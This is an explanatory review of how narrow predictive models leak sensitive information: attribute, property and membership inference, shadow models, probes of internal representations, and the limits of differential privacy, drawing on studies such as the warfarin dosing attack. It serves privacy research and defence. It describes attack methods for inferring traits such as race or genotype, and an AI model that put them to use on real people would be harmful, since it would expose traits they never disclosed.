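# Unintended Secondary Inferences from Narrow Predictive Models

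## What is a secondary inference, and what does a narrow model expose?

Organisations train machine-learning models to make particular predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a scan shows a disease. Developers train a model by giving it many past cases with known answers and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions come close to those answers. A narrow model is one that developers train and deploy to make a single stated prediction, called its intended task.

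A secondary inference is anything that someone learns about people from a model's outputs or inner workings beyond the model's intended task. From a narrow model that predicts a diagnosis, for example, someone might work out a patient's race, the share of women among the patients in the training data, or the name of the patient in an anonymous file. Developers seldom plan for such inferences. Many patterns that help to predict a disease also track age, sex or ancestry, so a model can learn to detect those traits too, which researchers call overlearning.

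Most of the technical work on the subject comes from computer security, which uses the terms "attack" and "attacker" even when the person drawing the inference might be an auditor or a curious employee.

### Four points of exposure

Suppose a hospital trains a model on past patients' chest X-rays, each labeled by a radiologist as showing pneumonia or not. Doctors then run new patients' X-rays through it. Information can leave this system at four points.

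Of everything a narrow model exposes, the predicted label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", carries the least information. It still changes the probability of other facts about the patient, such as age, since pneumonia is more common among older people. Someone who can submit many images also learns something from the pattern of labels.

Most models also compute a confidence score, such as 0.93 for pneumonia. Two patients with the same label can have quite different scores, and the difference carries information. Scores tend to be higher on images the model saw in training than on new ones. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) explains that a well-known family of attacks depends on this assumption.

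A neural network first turns the X-ray into a long list of numbers, called a representation (or embedding). The model's final step uses this list to compute a pneumonia score, but the list may also contain a lot of information that the final step ignores. A hospital might store representations to search for similar cases, or share them with another team as a compact substitute for the images. Anyone who has them can train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether sex or race can be predicted from them.

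The weights are the internal numbers that training has set. Anyone who has them can run the model as often as they like and compute a representation for any X-ray they possess. The weights also carry traces of the patients whose images were used in training, but no one can learn anything from the weights alone about a patient whose image has not yet been put into the model.

### Five questions an outsider might ask

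| Inference | The question, put to the hospital's model |
|---|---|
| Attribute inference | What undisclosed trait, such as race, does this one patient have? |
| Property inference, or distribution inference | What statistic describes the training data, such as the share of women? |
| Linkage | Do these two files belong to the same person, whoever that is? |
| Re-identification | Which named person does this nameless file belong to? |
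| Membership inference | Did this patient's X-ray form part of the training data? |

Membership inference is somewhat different because it establishes only that a person is in the dataset, and the attacker must usually have the person's record already. How much this matters depends on the dataset. If every patient in it had the same infection, membership reveals the infection. In the pneumonia archive, which includes X-rays of healthy lungs, membership shows little more than that someone once had an X-ray at that hospital.

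Re-identification usually works by linking an anonymized record to one that carries a name. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, recalls that a researcher found the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts in data that its publishers considered anonymous. The researcher did not have to break the protection, because it took no account of what other sources might contain.

Property inference leaks are hard to define because a model is meant to learn statistical regularities from its training data. Jayaraman and Evans observe that defining such a leak requires first deciding which regularities the model should capture and which are sensitive.

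"Attribute inference" has two meanings in the literature. The glossary of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), defines it as inferring sensitive attributes of a *training* record from partial knowledge of that record. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for inferring a trait of any person from the representation of that person's data, whether or not the data was used in training. Here the term covers both, but a result obtained under one meaning may not hold under the other.

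Such loose usage was common enough that *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) collected the existing formal definitions and rewrote them in one format, the privacy game. In a privacy game, a challenger draws data, trains a model and keeps one fact secret. The attacker gets a stated amount of access and guesses the fact. In the membership game, the challenger flips a coin to decide whether to hand over a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker has to tell which it is.

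Writing the attacks as games let the team prove which protections carry over to which attacks. A training method that caps what an attacker can gain in the membership game imposes the same cap in the attribute game. Under a mild assumption, a cap in the attribute game also implies one in the membership game, but it is looser by a factor equal to the number of values the attribute can take. Neither guarantee extends to property inference. A model can resist every attack on individual records and still reveal the make-up of its training group, or it can hide that make-up and still be vulnerable to attacks on individual records.

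The attribute result measures only the *extra* exposure of people whose records trained the model, because the game draws its target either from the training set or from the wider population. A model can score low in this game and still expose everyone equally.

### Whose information is at stake

The people in the pneumonia model's training data are the hospital's past patients. Membership and property inference concern these patients, and most formal defences are designed to protect them.

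A new patient contributed nothing to training, but the model still produces a label, a score and a representation from her X-ray, any of which might reveal a trait she never disclosed. Salem and colleagues distinguish a game for training members from one for the general population, and they call it debatable whether success in the population game counts as a privacy risk. They leave the choice to the model's owner, who will pick the game for training members if worried only about the training data.

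A model can also expose people who have had no contact with the hospital but resemble those who have. Once the model has captured a link between a visible feature and a hidden trait, anyone with the model can use that link to infer the trait in them. They never gave consent, and the hospital has no record of them that they could ask it to delete.

### Access, auxiliary data and shadow models

How much an attacker can learn depends heavily on their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. The service may return a confidence score for every label or only the top label, and it may limit the number of queries. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights and therefore the representations. Salem and colleagues place a range of "grey-box" cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture or the public model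 its developers started from. A service that returned representations but kept its weights private would also be a grey-box case.

The boundary between black-box and white-box access is not firm. An app that runs the model on a phone gives every user the weights. With enough queries, an attacker may also be able to build a working imitation of a model and study its internals. Liu and colleagues point out that much of the black-box literature assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture, which an ordinary customer of a hospital's software would not know.

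Most attacks also need auxiliary data, meaning labelled data that the attacker or auditor already holds. Training a probe for race, for example, requires X-rays from people whose race is on record. Some experiments give the attacker part of the real training set, while others provide a separate sample from the same population. An attacker with part of the hospital's own archive has a large advantage over one with a public dataset from another country, so the success rate of one is weak evidence of how well the other would do.

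Attackers often use auxiliary data to build shadow models, which are imitations of the target model. An attacker cannot check a guess about the target's training data, but knows what data each imitation was trained on. To estimate the share of women in the hospital's archive, a researcher would train some imitations on data with few women and others on data with many, then train a second classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs. The researcher would then apply that classifier to the target's outputs. Membership inference uses the same procedure, except that the imitations differ in whether their training data included a given record.

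NIST describes a membership inference attack that requires thousands of shadow models, and another that needs much less computation because it only checks whether the model's error on a record is below its average error in training. The two have similar precision when false alarms must be rare, so an attack that needs more computation is not necessarily more dangerous.

### Why a success rate means little alone

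Suppose an attacker guesses patients' ethnicity from the pneumonia model's outputs and is right 84% of the time. If 80% of the hospital's patients belong to one group, someone without the model could guess that group every time and be right 80% of the time. That 80% is the baseline, which measures how well someone can guess the trait without the model, using known facts, population statistics or the intended label.

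Salem and colleagues recommend reporting the attacker's advantage over the baseline. If *p* is the attacker's success rate and *G* the baseline rate,

advantage = (*p* − *G*) / (1 − *G*).

An advantage of zero means the model added nothing, and one means a perfect attack. In the example, the advantage is 0.04/0.20, or 0.2. At a hospital with two groups of equal size, the same 84% accuracy would give an advantage of 0.68.

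Choosing the right baseline is hard because nobody knows exactly what a real attacker already knows. The diagnosis may hint at age, and someone who holds the X-ray could train a classifier for sex on the image without using the hospital's model. Researchers disagree about how many published attribute inferences amount to more than imputation, which is filling in a missing value from correlations that anyone could use. One partial solution is to design the test so that the attacker must choose between two equally likely values. This fixes the blind-guess rate at one half but does not remove the hints from other known facts.

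Many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases an attack catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a "yes" moves. For a probe that scores patients for "female", the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUROC compares one member of each group, so it does not rise merely because one group is larger. It still needs a baseline, because an AUROC of 0.80 for sex is unremarkable if height and diagnosis together already give 0.78.

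Averages can also hide the people most at risk. An attack may do no better than chance across all patients yet be reliable for a few unusual ones. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure how many true cases an attack finds while keeping false alarms very low.

All such experiments are also limited because they can't establish the most an attacker could learn. A successful attack proves that at least the information it recovered can leak, but when an attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Researchers use a mathematical guarantee to set an upper limit on what any attacker could learn.

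### Differential privacy, and what it leaves alone

Differential privacy is a promise about one person's contribution. It requires that the result of an analysis be almost equally likely whether or not that person's record went in. The analysis must therefore include some randomness. In Dwork's formulation, a randomised procedure *K* is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in at most one row and for every set *S* of possible results,

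Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*K*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

For the hospital, *K* is the whole training process, and *S* might be "all models that give this X-ray a score above 0.9". With ε at 0.1, including one patient's record can make training at most about 10.5% more likely to produce such a model. Developers typically achieve this with a neural network by limiting how far any single example can move the weights at each step and then adding random noise.

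The guarantee weakens as ε increases. At ε = 10, including a person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 22,000. Jayaraman and Evans show that adding the record could then raise that probability from 0.0001 to 0.9999. Large values are common in practice, and NIST gives an ε of 19.61 for the 2020 US Census release.

The usual way of reporting the guarantee can also make it look weaker than it is. Practitioners often state ε together with δ, a small allowance for failure. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* considers a standard noise-adding method with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001. Those two numbers alone would allow an attacker to detect almost 90% of members with about 10% false alarms. A full analysis of the same method shows that even an attacker who accepts 40% false alarms would miss about 40% of members.

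Differential privacy limits how much any single row can affect a model. Removing one woman from an archive of thousands hardly changes the share of women in it, so this limit does not hide that share. NIST cites negative results from attempts to prevent property inference with differential privacy.

Differential privacy does not block conclusions about a person that follow from a general pattern. The standard illustration is Dwork's parable of Mary, a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. They would have gone up whether or not she took part, so the harm came from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding may also help her, if she decides to quit. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that a definition comparing what people knew about Mary before and after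 the study would treat the discovery itself as a privacy violation.

The same reasoning applies to sensitive traits, though less comfortably. In 2021 Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from surname and place of residence. Predictors using differentially private census data appeared to be as accurate as one using the older 2010 data, and the team took this as a sign that the protection was incomplete. Ten specialists argued in reply, in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), that the predictor captures a relationship between names, places and ethnicity across a population, and that to object to its use on an individual is to "define science to be a privacy attack".

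They are right about what differential privacy guarantees, but the definition doesn't settle whether a voter has lost something when a stranger can guess her ethnicity. The new patient at the hospital is in the same position as the voter. Her X-ray was never in the training data, so no value of ε, however small, limits what the finished model can reveal about her.

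## Can a prediction reveal a sensitive fact about the person it is about?

A model's output can reveal a hidden trait whenever people with the trait tend to get different outputs than people without it, which is true of many models. Researchers have disagreed since 2014 about how much an attacker gains from the output, because the attacker could often have guessed the trait reasonably well without it.

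### From an output to a guess

Suppose someone wants to know whether a hospital patient drinks heavily. They know her age and sex and have seen the score a model gave her for some disease. They can combine these facts using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

For each possible answer, the attacker needs two numbers. The prior is how common that answer is among people of her age and sex. The likelihood is how often people for whom that answer is true get the score she got. The attacker multiplies the two and picks the answer with the largest product. If *t* is a possible value of the hidden trait, *k* the known facts and *y* the output,

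Pr(*t* | *k*, *y*) ∝ Pr(*t* | *k*) × Pr(*y* | *t*, *k*).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all of them turns the products into probabilities.

The model affects only the likelihood, which is the probability of the patient's score given their drinking habits. If drinking habits are one of the model's inputs, the attacker can enter each possible value in turn and see which output best fits the patient's score. Otherwise, the attacker needs data on other patients' drinking habits and scores.

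Suppose 20% of patients drink heavily, and the model gives a high score to 60% of heavy drinkers and 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, 120 of the 200 heavy drinkers get a high score, and so do 160 of the other 800. A patient with a high score therefore has a 43% chance (120 in 280) of being a heavy drinker, compared with 11% (80 in 720) for a patient with a low score.

However, the attacker's best single guess is still "no", even for someone with a high score. A high score is three times as common among heavy drinkers as among others, and it would have to be more than four times as common to make "yes" the better guess. An attacker who wants to be right as often as possible therefore guesses "no" for everyone and is right 80% of the time, the same as without the model. Measured by accuracy, the model leaks nothing. But an attacker who wants a list of probable heavy drinkers can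 now draw up one that is 43% correct instead of 20%. The AUROC, at 0.70, does reflect this leak.

### The warfarin study

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues carried out the first well-known attack of this kind in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). They studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The genes VKORC1 and CYP2C9 affect the dose a patient needs, so researchers have built models that predict it from genotype, medical history and traits such as age, height, weight and race.

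The team trained a standard model of this type, a linear regression, on 2,644 patients from an international research consortium and kept another 853 for testing. They then tried to use the model to infer a patient's unknown traits from the dose. Their attacker had the model, the overall frequency of each trait, some facts about the target patient, and the actual dose on which the patient's treatment had settled, not the model's prediction of it.

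The attack starts by listing every complete patient record that agrees with the known facts, including every possible genotype. It runs each record through the model and compares the predicted dose with the real one. Records whose predictions come close get more weight, according to how often the model makes errors of that size. The attack also weights each record by how common its traits are. Finally, it adds up the weights for each genotype:

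weight(*g*) = Σ Pr(real dose *y* | predicted dose *f*(*x*)) × Π *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all candidate records *x* with genotype *g*, and *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the frequency of each trait value. The genotype with the largest total is the guess.

Always guessing the most common of VKORC1's three possible genotypes would be right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, an advantage of 0.34 on the scale where 1 is a perfect attack. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common genotype, which 75% of patients have.

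Comparing the attack with the 36% baseline overstates how much the attack adds, because the baseline assumes no knowledge of the patient, not even the dose. A good deal about the gene can be inferred from the dose alone. *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants* reports that variants of VKORC1 explain about 27% of the differences between patients in their stable dose. Fredrikson and colleagues provided a better comparison by training a second model directly on the patient records to predict genotype. It was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. An attacker who already had records like these would therefore not need the dosing model, but for one without them, the published model was a fairly good substitute.

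The attack was also about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients held out of it. Only that small part of the leak came from having taken part in the study, and the rest applied to any warfarin patient.

### Privacy noise and patient safety

The team next trained versions of the model with differential privacy and simulated a clinical trial to see how the added noise would affect patients. One group started on the usual fixed dose of 10 mg a day, one on the dose predicted by the ordinary model and one on the dose predicted by the private model. The simulation tracked their blood clotting for 90 days, with regular dose adjustments, and converted the results into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

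With ε at 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5 points better than the baseline. But for ε of 5 or less, the private models did more harm than the fixed dose, which uses no genetic information, with a risk of death up to 1.26 times as high. The private models became safer than the fixed dose only at an ε of about 20 or more, where they gave little protection. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that no setting of the methods they tested was acceptable for this use, and that restricting access to the model might be better.

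### Zhao and colleagues find the attack infeasible

The warfarin model predicted a quantity, but many narrow models sort people into classes, and the attack worked less well on those. Yeom and colleagues had proposed in 2018 to use membership inference for attribute inference. The attacker fills in each possible value of the missing trait and tries to determine which version of the record was in the training data.

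Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, found that using membership attacks to infer the exact value of a sensitive attribute fails on classifiers. A membership attack can often tell a training record from a randomly chosen stranger's record, but to infer an attribute, the attacker must tell the true record from a near copy with one value changed. The team tested five membership attacks on neural networks and three other kinds of model. None could reliably tell such records apart, so they were almost no help in inferring the attribute, even on models that had badly overfitted (fitted the quirks of their training data). The attacks did better when the attacker only had to get close to the true value, especially on overfitted models.

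The team also proved that any attribute attack needs this finer distinction. Their proof assumes that the near copies are about as plausible in the general population as the real record. That assumption doesn't hold if the known facts already make one value much more likely, as a warfarin dose does. So the result limits what attackers can learn from a record's presence in the training data, but not what they can learn from general patterns.

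### Stronger attacks, and what they rely on

*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) introduces two attacks that use such patterns. Both assume the attacker knows the correct answer to the model's intended task, such as the person's actual income bracket. The first attack enters each possible value of the hidden trait and reads the model's confidence score. If only one value leads the model to the correct answer, the attack chooses that value. If several do, it chooses the one with the highest confidence. If none does, it chooses the one with the lowest confidence.

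The second attack uses only the predicted label, so the model's owner can't stop it by rounding or hiding the confidence scores. The attacker finds the people for whom exactly one value of the trait makes the model's prediction correct, treats that value as true, and trains a new classifier on those cases to guess the trait for everyone else.

One test used a survey-based model that predicts how happy people are in their marriages. The hidden trait was whether a person had watched an X-rated film in the past year, and 19.8% of people had. As in the worked example, answering "no" for everyone is 80.2% accurate but identifies none of them. The team therefore argued for measures that give no credit for always choosing the more common answer. Their attacks beat earlier ones on those measures, but did little better than random guessing against a neural network trained on this survey.

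Their attacks looked much stronger on US census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 and the hidden trait is marital status. But when the target was a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, the confidence attack nearly matched the rule "high earners are married". According to the published counts, it labeled 8,678 of the 8,773 high earners as married, and only 230 of the 26,449 other people. Anyone who knows a person's income could apply that rule without a model, and it is right for 70.1% of people in the dataset, compared with 70.3% for the attack. The study compared the attacks with random guessing and with always choosing the more common answer, neither of which uses the income that the attacker is assumed to know.

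The same study does contain a result that a general pattern is unlikely to explain. A decision tree trained on 331 people predicted how they liked their steak cooked, and the attack used it to infer their age group. For 75 of them, only one age group made the tree predict their steak preference correctly, and the attack was right about 72 of those 75. Steak preferences surely don't reveal age that precisely, so the tree had probably memorised some of its respondents. The team had too little data to check this by leaving some people out of the training set.

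This seems to conflict with the finding that the attack is infeasible, but the difference may be due to the kind of data used. Mehnaz and colleagues say attribute inference is not a realistic threat when records have many attributes, because the prediction depends very little on each one. Zhao and colleagues' test data included shopping records, and changing one purchase barely alters such a record.

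### Inference or imputation?

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared attribute inference with imputation, which does not use the target model. They trained neural networks on 50,000 records from each of two datasets, one of Texas hospital patients and one from the US census. They gave the attacker using imputation the same auxiliary data as the attacker with access to the model.

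In three of four tests, always guessing the most common value beat three of the existing attacks, including the researchers' own reconstruction of the confidence attack by Mehnaz and colleagues. One attack consistently beat this guess, but it incorporated imputation and was about as accurate as imputation alone.

They then set a task closer to what a real attacker might want. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic out of 10,000 whose records were used to train the hospital model. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so a random list would be about 28% correct. The table shows what share of the 100 were Hispanic, depending on how many records with known ethnicity the attacker could learn from.

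| Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and white-box access | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made no clear difference. With 50 records, imputation was no better than chance, while an attacker who could look inside the model was correct about half the time. This white-box attack enters every patient as Hispanic and finds the ten neurons, the network's basic computing units, whose activity best separates patients who are actually Hispanic from those who aren't. It needs few examples because the model has already learned from 50,000 patients which traits go together. Without imputation, confidence scores were no better than chance.

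The size of that benefit is uncertain because it depends on how good the imputation is. In the census data, where the task was to find Asian respondents, imputation was 91% correct with 5,000 records, 25% with 500 and 55% with 50. Imputation shouldn't improve when the attacker has less data, so the imputing network was probably poorly suited to small samples. A better network might have narrowed the gap.

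Jayaraman and Evans also asked whether the model was leaking facts about individual training records or about the population they came from. They removed the patients whom the white-box attack exposed most clearly, about 39 on average, and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, although the new model was not trained on their records. Training with differential privacy at an ε of 1 did not help either. The white-box attack on the resulting hospital model was 49% correct for patients in the training data and 48% for others. The model was therefore mainly leaking a pattern in the population, and a patient could not have avoided this by withholding her data.

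The warfarin study seems to conflict with this, since an ε of 1 nearly stopped the attack. The size of the training data probably explains the difference. Noise that hides one person among 50,000 can leave the general pattern intact, and the private census model was still 86% accurate at its intended task. With only 2,644 warfarin patients, the noise seems to have damaged the pattern, and that damage both protected patients' genotypes and made the doses dangerous.

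Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in 2016 that such a leak is ordinary statistical inference. The ten specialists later made a similar argument about guessing voters' ethnicity. Jayaraman and Evans agree if the pattern is already public. If it isn't, they argue, releasing the model gives attackers information they did not have, and the person harmed has no reason to care whether that information came from her own record.

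### What explanations add

Some services also publish an explanation of each prediction, usually a list of numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered the score. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested whether an attacker could infer race and sex from these numbers. They used four datasets, including COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants in Florida reoffended. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases an attack finds with the share of its positive guesses that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

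When race was one of the model's inputs, the attack could infer it almost perfectly from the explanations. On the COMPAS dataset, it reached an F1 score of 1.00 using one type of explanation, compared with 0.69 using predictions alone. This is expected because the explanation includes a number for the effect of race, and that number differs between racial groups.

When the developers left race and sex out of the model, the advantage of explanations over predictions nearly disappeared. The score for race on COMPAS was 0.65 with explanations and 0.64 with predictions. On the other datasets, explanations sometimes did slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations expose more than predictions in both situations, but their figures support this much better when the model includes race and sex.

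The F1 score can also make an attack look more effective than it is. In the credit data, the F1 scores for race were about 0.8, and about 70% of positive guesses were correct. If 70% of applicants belong to the group being guessed, answering "yes" for everyone would score 0.82.

Their second experiment also lacks the most useful baseline, which is an attempt to predict race directly from the other inputs. The attacker supplies all of those inputs, and the explanation is calculated from them. The study instead shows that the individual inputs have almost no correlation with race. This doesn't rule out predicting race from the inputs, because several inputs together can predict a trait that none of them predicts alone.

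### The debate since 2025

Recent work mostly accepts that an attack's results must be compared with what can be inferred without the model. *DeSIA* (2025) calls this problem "the imputation issue" and notes that newer studies, often of image models, measure inference both with and without the model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) likewise holds that a result matters for privacy only if it measures the signal added beyond what population frequencies and ordinary imputation provide.

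Another kind of baseline compares people in the training data with people outside it. Like the attribute game, this comparison measures only the extra exposure of people who contributed their data. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) traces how the baseline came into use.

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) present the main challenge to the imputation argument in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*. They object that imputation does well only when the attacker's auxiliary data follow the same patterns as the training records, a condition they consider unrealistic. They built 19 versions of each of two datasets, varying how strongly the hidden trait correlated with the model's output. Their confidence-based and label-only attacks generally improved as the correlation grew stronger. Imputation fell behind because its auxiliary data lacked the strong correlation.

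The experiment shows that a model can reveal a pattern an outsider would get wrong, and it supports the view that the attacks work by recovering a correlation. But the researchers created the mismatch themselves, so the experiment does not show how often real training data differ that much from what outsiders know.

Their more practical finding is that an attack can be more accurate for some groups than for others. When they strengthened the link among women and weakened it among men, the attacks became more accurate for women and less accurate for men. An attack with poor average accuracy may therefore still be reliable for one group. An attacker can identify that group without any labelled data by changing the hidden trait in each query and measuring how far the confidence score moves.

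### When the model is to blame

The fairest test compares two attackers who have the same facts and auxiliary data, but only one of whom can use the model. Withdrawing the model would not prevent any inference that the attacker without it can make. By this test, the income model contributes almost nothing to exposing who is married, because the attacker infers this almost entirely from knowing people's incomes.

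A model clearly causes a leak when its output carries information from an input that the attacker cannot see. Suppose a hospital enters a patient's drinking history into a risk model and sends only the score to her employer. The employer may know that drinking raises the risk, but without the score could not use that knowledge to infer anything about this patient. *Robust Privacy* (2026) interprets the warfarin attack as this kind of leak, through the predicted dose. The original attacker, however, used the patient's real dose, which would have revealed something about her genes even if nobody had built a model.

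A model is also responsible when it supplies a pattern that the attacker could not have learned elsewhere, as the hospital model did for the attacker with only 50 records. That responsibility shrinks if someone later publishes the same pattern or a similar dataset. Such publication doesn't reduce a model's responsibility for revealing what it has memorised, because the general pattern doesn't show what the model has stored about one person. The warfarin model's extra 3 points of accuracy on its own training patients are a small example of memorisation.

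## Why do a model's internal representations carry attributes it was not trained to predict?

A model's internal representation of a person contains dozens or even thousands of numbers, and it often reveals much more to an attacker than a single score does. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained networks to tell men from women in photographs. They found that the representations also revealed people's race and, in another set of photos, often which of 500 people a photo showed. They called this overlearning, and later studies have built on their experiments.

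### The encoder and the classifier

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, computes a new list and passes it up. Song and Shmatikov divide the network into an encoder *E* and a classifier *C*. The encoder turns an input *x*, such as a photo, into a representation *z*, and the classifier turns *z* into a prediction *y*:

*z* = *E*(*x*), *y* = *C*(*z*).

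In an image model, the encoder usually does most of the computation. The classifier may be a single layer that multiplies each number in *z* by a weight and adds the results.

Training doesn't stop the encoder from passing on information that the classifier doesn't need. Suppose the pneumonia model's representation had only two numbers, one that rose with cloudy patches in the lungs and one that rose with the size of the ribcage. The classifier could give the second number a weight of zero, so including it wouldn't make the pneumonia predictions worse. Anyone who obtained the representation could still use that number to guess the patient's sex.

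Partly to protect privacy, some systems run the encoder on the user's phone and the classifier on a server. The phone sends the server the representation instead of the photo, which protects the user only if the representation reveals little beyond the intended prediction.

### Why general features survive training

The lowest layers of an image network detect simple patterns, such as edges and patches of colour, which are useful for almost any task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how many layers up this generality extends. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, in half and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the lower layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the categories.

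The first two layers worked almost as well for the new categories as for the old ones. Copying more layers reduced accuracy, partly because the upper layers had specialised in their original categories. The copied layers were also less useful when one network had learned man-made objects and the other had to recognise natural ones.

Some information about an image reaches a network's upper layers even before training, because random weights transform the image without erasing it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of large letters made up of small letters and ran them through a network with random weights. A simple classifier could identify the large letter from the activations in an upper layer more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training the network to predict one feature made that feature easier to identify and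 the others harder, though a classifier could still identify the others more often than chance.

### Reading a trait with a probe

Hermann and Lampinen's simple classifier is a probe. An attacker can train one by running labelled photos through the encoder, without seeing its weights, and then apply it to the representation of someone whose photo they have never seen.

Researchers have also used probes to study how networks work. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) notes that, for some tasks, the upper layers of an image network have discarded a surprising amount of detail. One might therefore expect the upper layers of a gender classifier to have discarded information about race.

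A failed probe is weak evidence that a representation lacks an attribute, because the attacker may have trained the probe badly. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of face recognition, notes that accuracy at chance sets no useful limit on what a representation reveals. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a probe's accuracy rose from 50% to 89% after they balanced its training data across the values of the attribute.

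### The seven datasets

Song and Shmatikov trained a network for each of seven datasets and probed its last layer before the prediction. The attacker's labelled auxiliary dataset was half the size of the network's training set. The table's last column gives the attacker's advantage over always guessing the most common answer, where 1 is a perfect attack.

| Data and intended task | Trait | Majority guess | Probe | Advantage |
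|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records: is a mortality index above zero? | Age, in nine ranges | 16.0% | 32.5% | 0.20 |
| UTKFace photos: gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 0.34 |
| FaceScrub photos: gender | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 0.33 |
| Photos of places: indoors or outdoors? | Which of 365 types of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 0.30 |
| Tweets: author's age | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% | 0.34 |
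| Yelp reviews: score given | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% | 0.20 |
| Flickr photos: who is this? | Do two faces come from the same photo? | 68.5% | 88.0% | 0.62 |

The probe beat the majority guess on every dataset, so the upper layers had kept information that the intended task did not require. Song and Shmatikov say these traits are not statistically correlated with the intended tasks. As evidence, they report Cramér's V values from 0.033 to 0.149, on a scale from 0 for no correlation to 1 for a perfect one.

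Some of these values cannot be right. Each person in FaceScrub has one recorded gender, so identity determines gender, and Cramér's V should be 1 instead of the published 0.044. It should also be 1 for scenes, since each type of scene is either indoors or outdoors. The published figures are close to what the formula gives if one divides by the larger number of categories instead of the smaller. The same correction raises the figure for gender and race only from 0.035 to about 0.07, so that correlation is still weak.

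A strong correlation between the intended label and a trait matters because the label alone then reveals something about the trait. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, criticise Song and Shmatikov for not taking this into account. This correlation explains little of the FaceScrub result. Someone who knew only a person's gender could guess the most common man or woman in the dataset and would be right at most 2.8% of the time, far below the probe's 34%. The label could explain more of the Twitter result, because all of an author's tweets presumably have the same age label.

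The correlation may also explain why a gender classifier would learn to recognise individuals, even though identifying them was not part of its stated task. The same 500 people appear in the training and test photos, so remembering what a particular man looks like helps the network label his other photos correctly.

### Races missing from the training data

That explanation does not work for race. Song and Shmatikov trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of only one race, and then used a probe to separate White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. The probe was right between 60.8% and 62.0% of the time, almost the same as when the classifier was trained on faces of every race.

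The gender classifiers could not have learned race as a category, because each was trained on faces of only one race. The probe learned the categories from its own labelled photos, and the classifiers supplied enough detail about faces to tell the races apart. Developers can't remove such a trait with the usual methods, because those methods need examples of it in the training data.

Song and Shmatikov did not run the same probe on an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that such a probe might have done better than chance, so some of the 61% may reflect information that almost any network preserves from a photo, even one that has learned nothing about gender.

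Song and Shmatikov compared a gender classifier with a network trained to predict race to see where the overlap between tasks arises. The lower layers of the two networks computed very similar features from early in training. Song and Shmatikov also suspected that varied training data makes overlearning more likely. When they trained gender classifiers on equal numbers of photos, the representations changed more from their random starting point if the photos showed 500 people rather than 50. This fits the idea, but the comparison does not measure how much the representations revealed about other attributes.

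### Reusing the trained layers

Someone who has a trained model can also repurpose it by keeping some of its layers, adding a new classifier on top and training the combination on a small dataset labelled with a different trait. Unlike a probe, the new model takes ordinary photos or text as input, so its owner can use it on people who never had any contact with the original service.

Song and Shmatikov repurposed models using new datasets 2% to 10% of the size of the original ones. They compared each repurposed model with one trained from scratch on the same small dataset. Reuse helped most in identifying people, adding 7 to 15 percentage points of accuracy for faces in FaceScrub and 7 to 13 for tweet authors. For race, it added 0.3 to 4.7 points.

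Their figures for the medical records contradict their claim that the repurposed models always did better. On those records, the repurposed model did worse at three of the five dataset sizes and was never more than 0.4 points ahead. The records consisted of 112 yes-or-no entries, so the lower layers may have had few general patterns to learn that were worth reusing.

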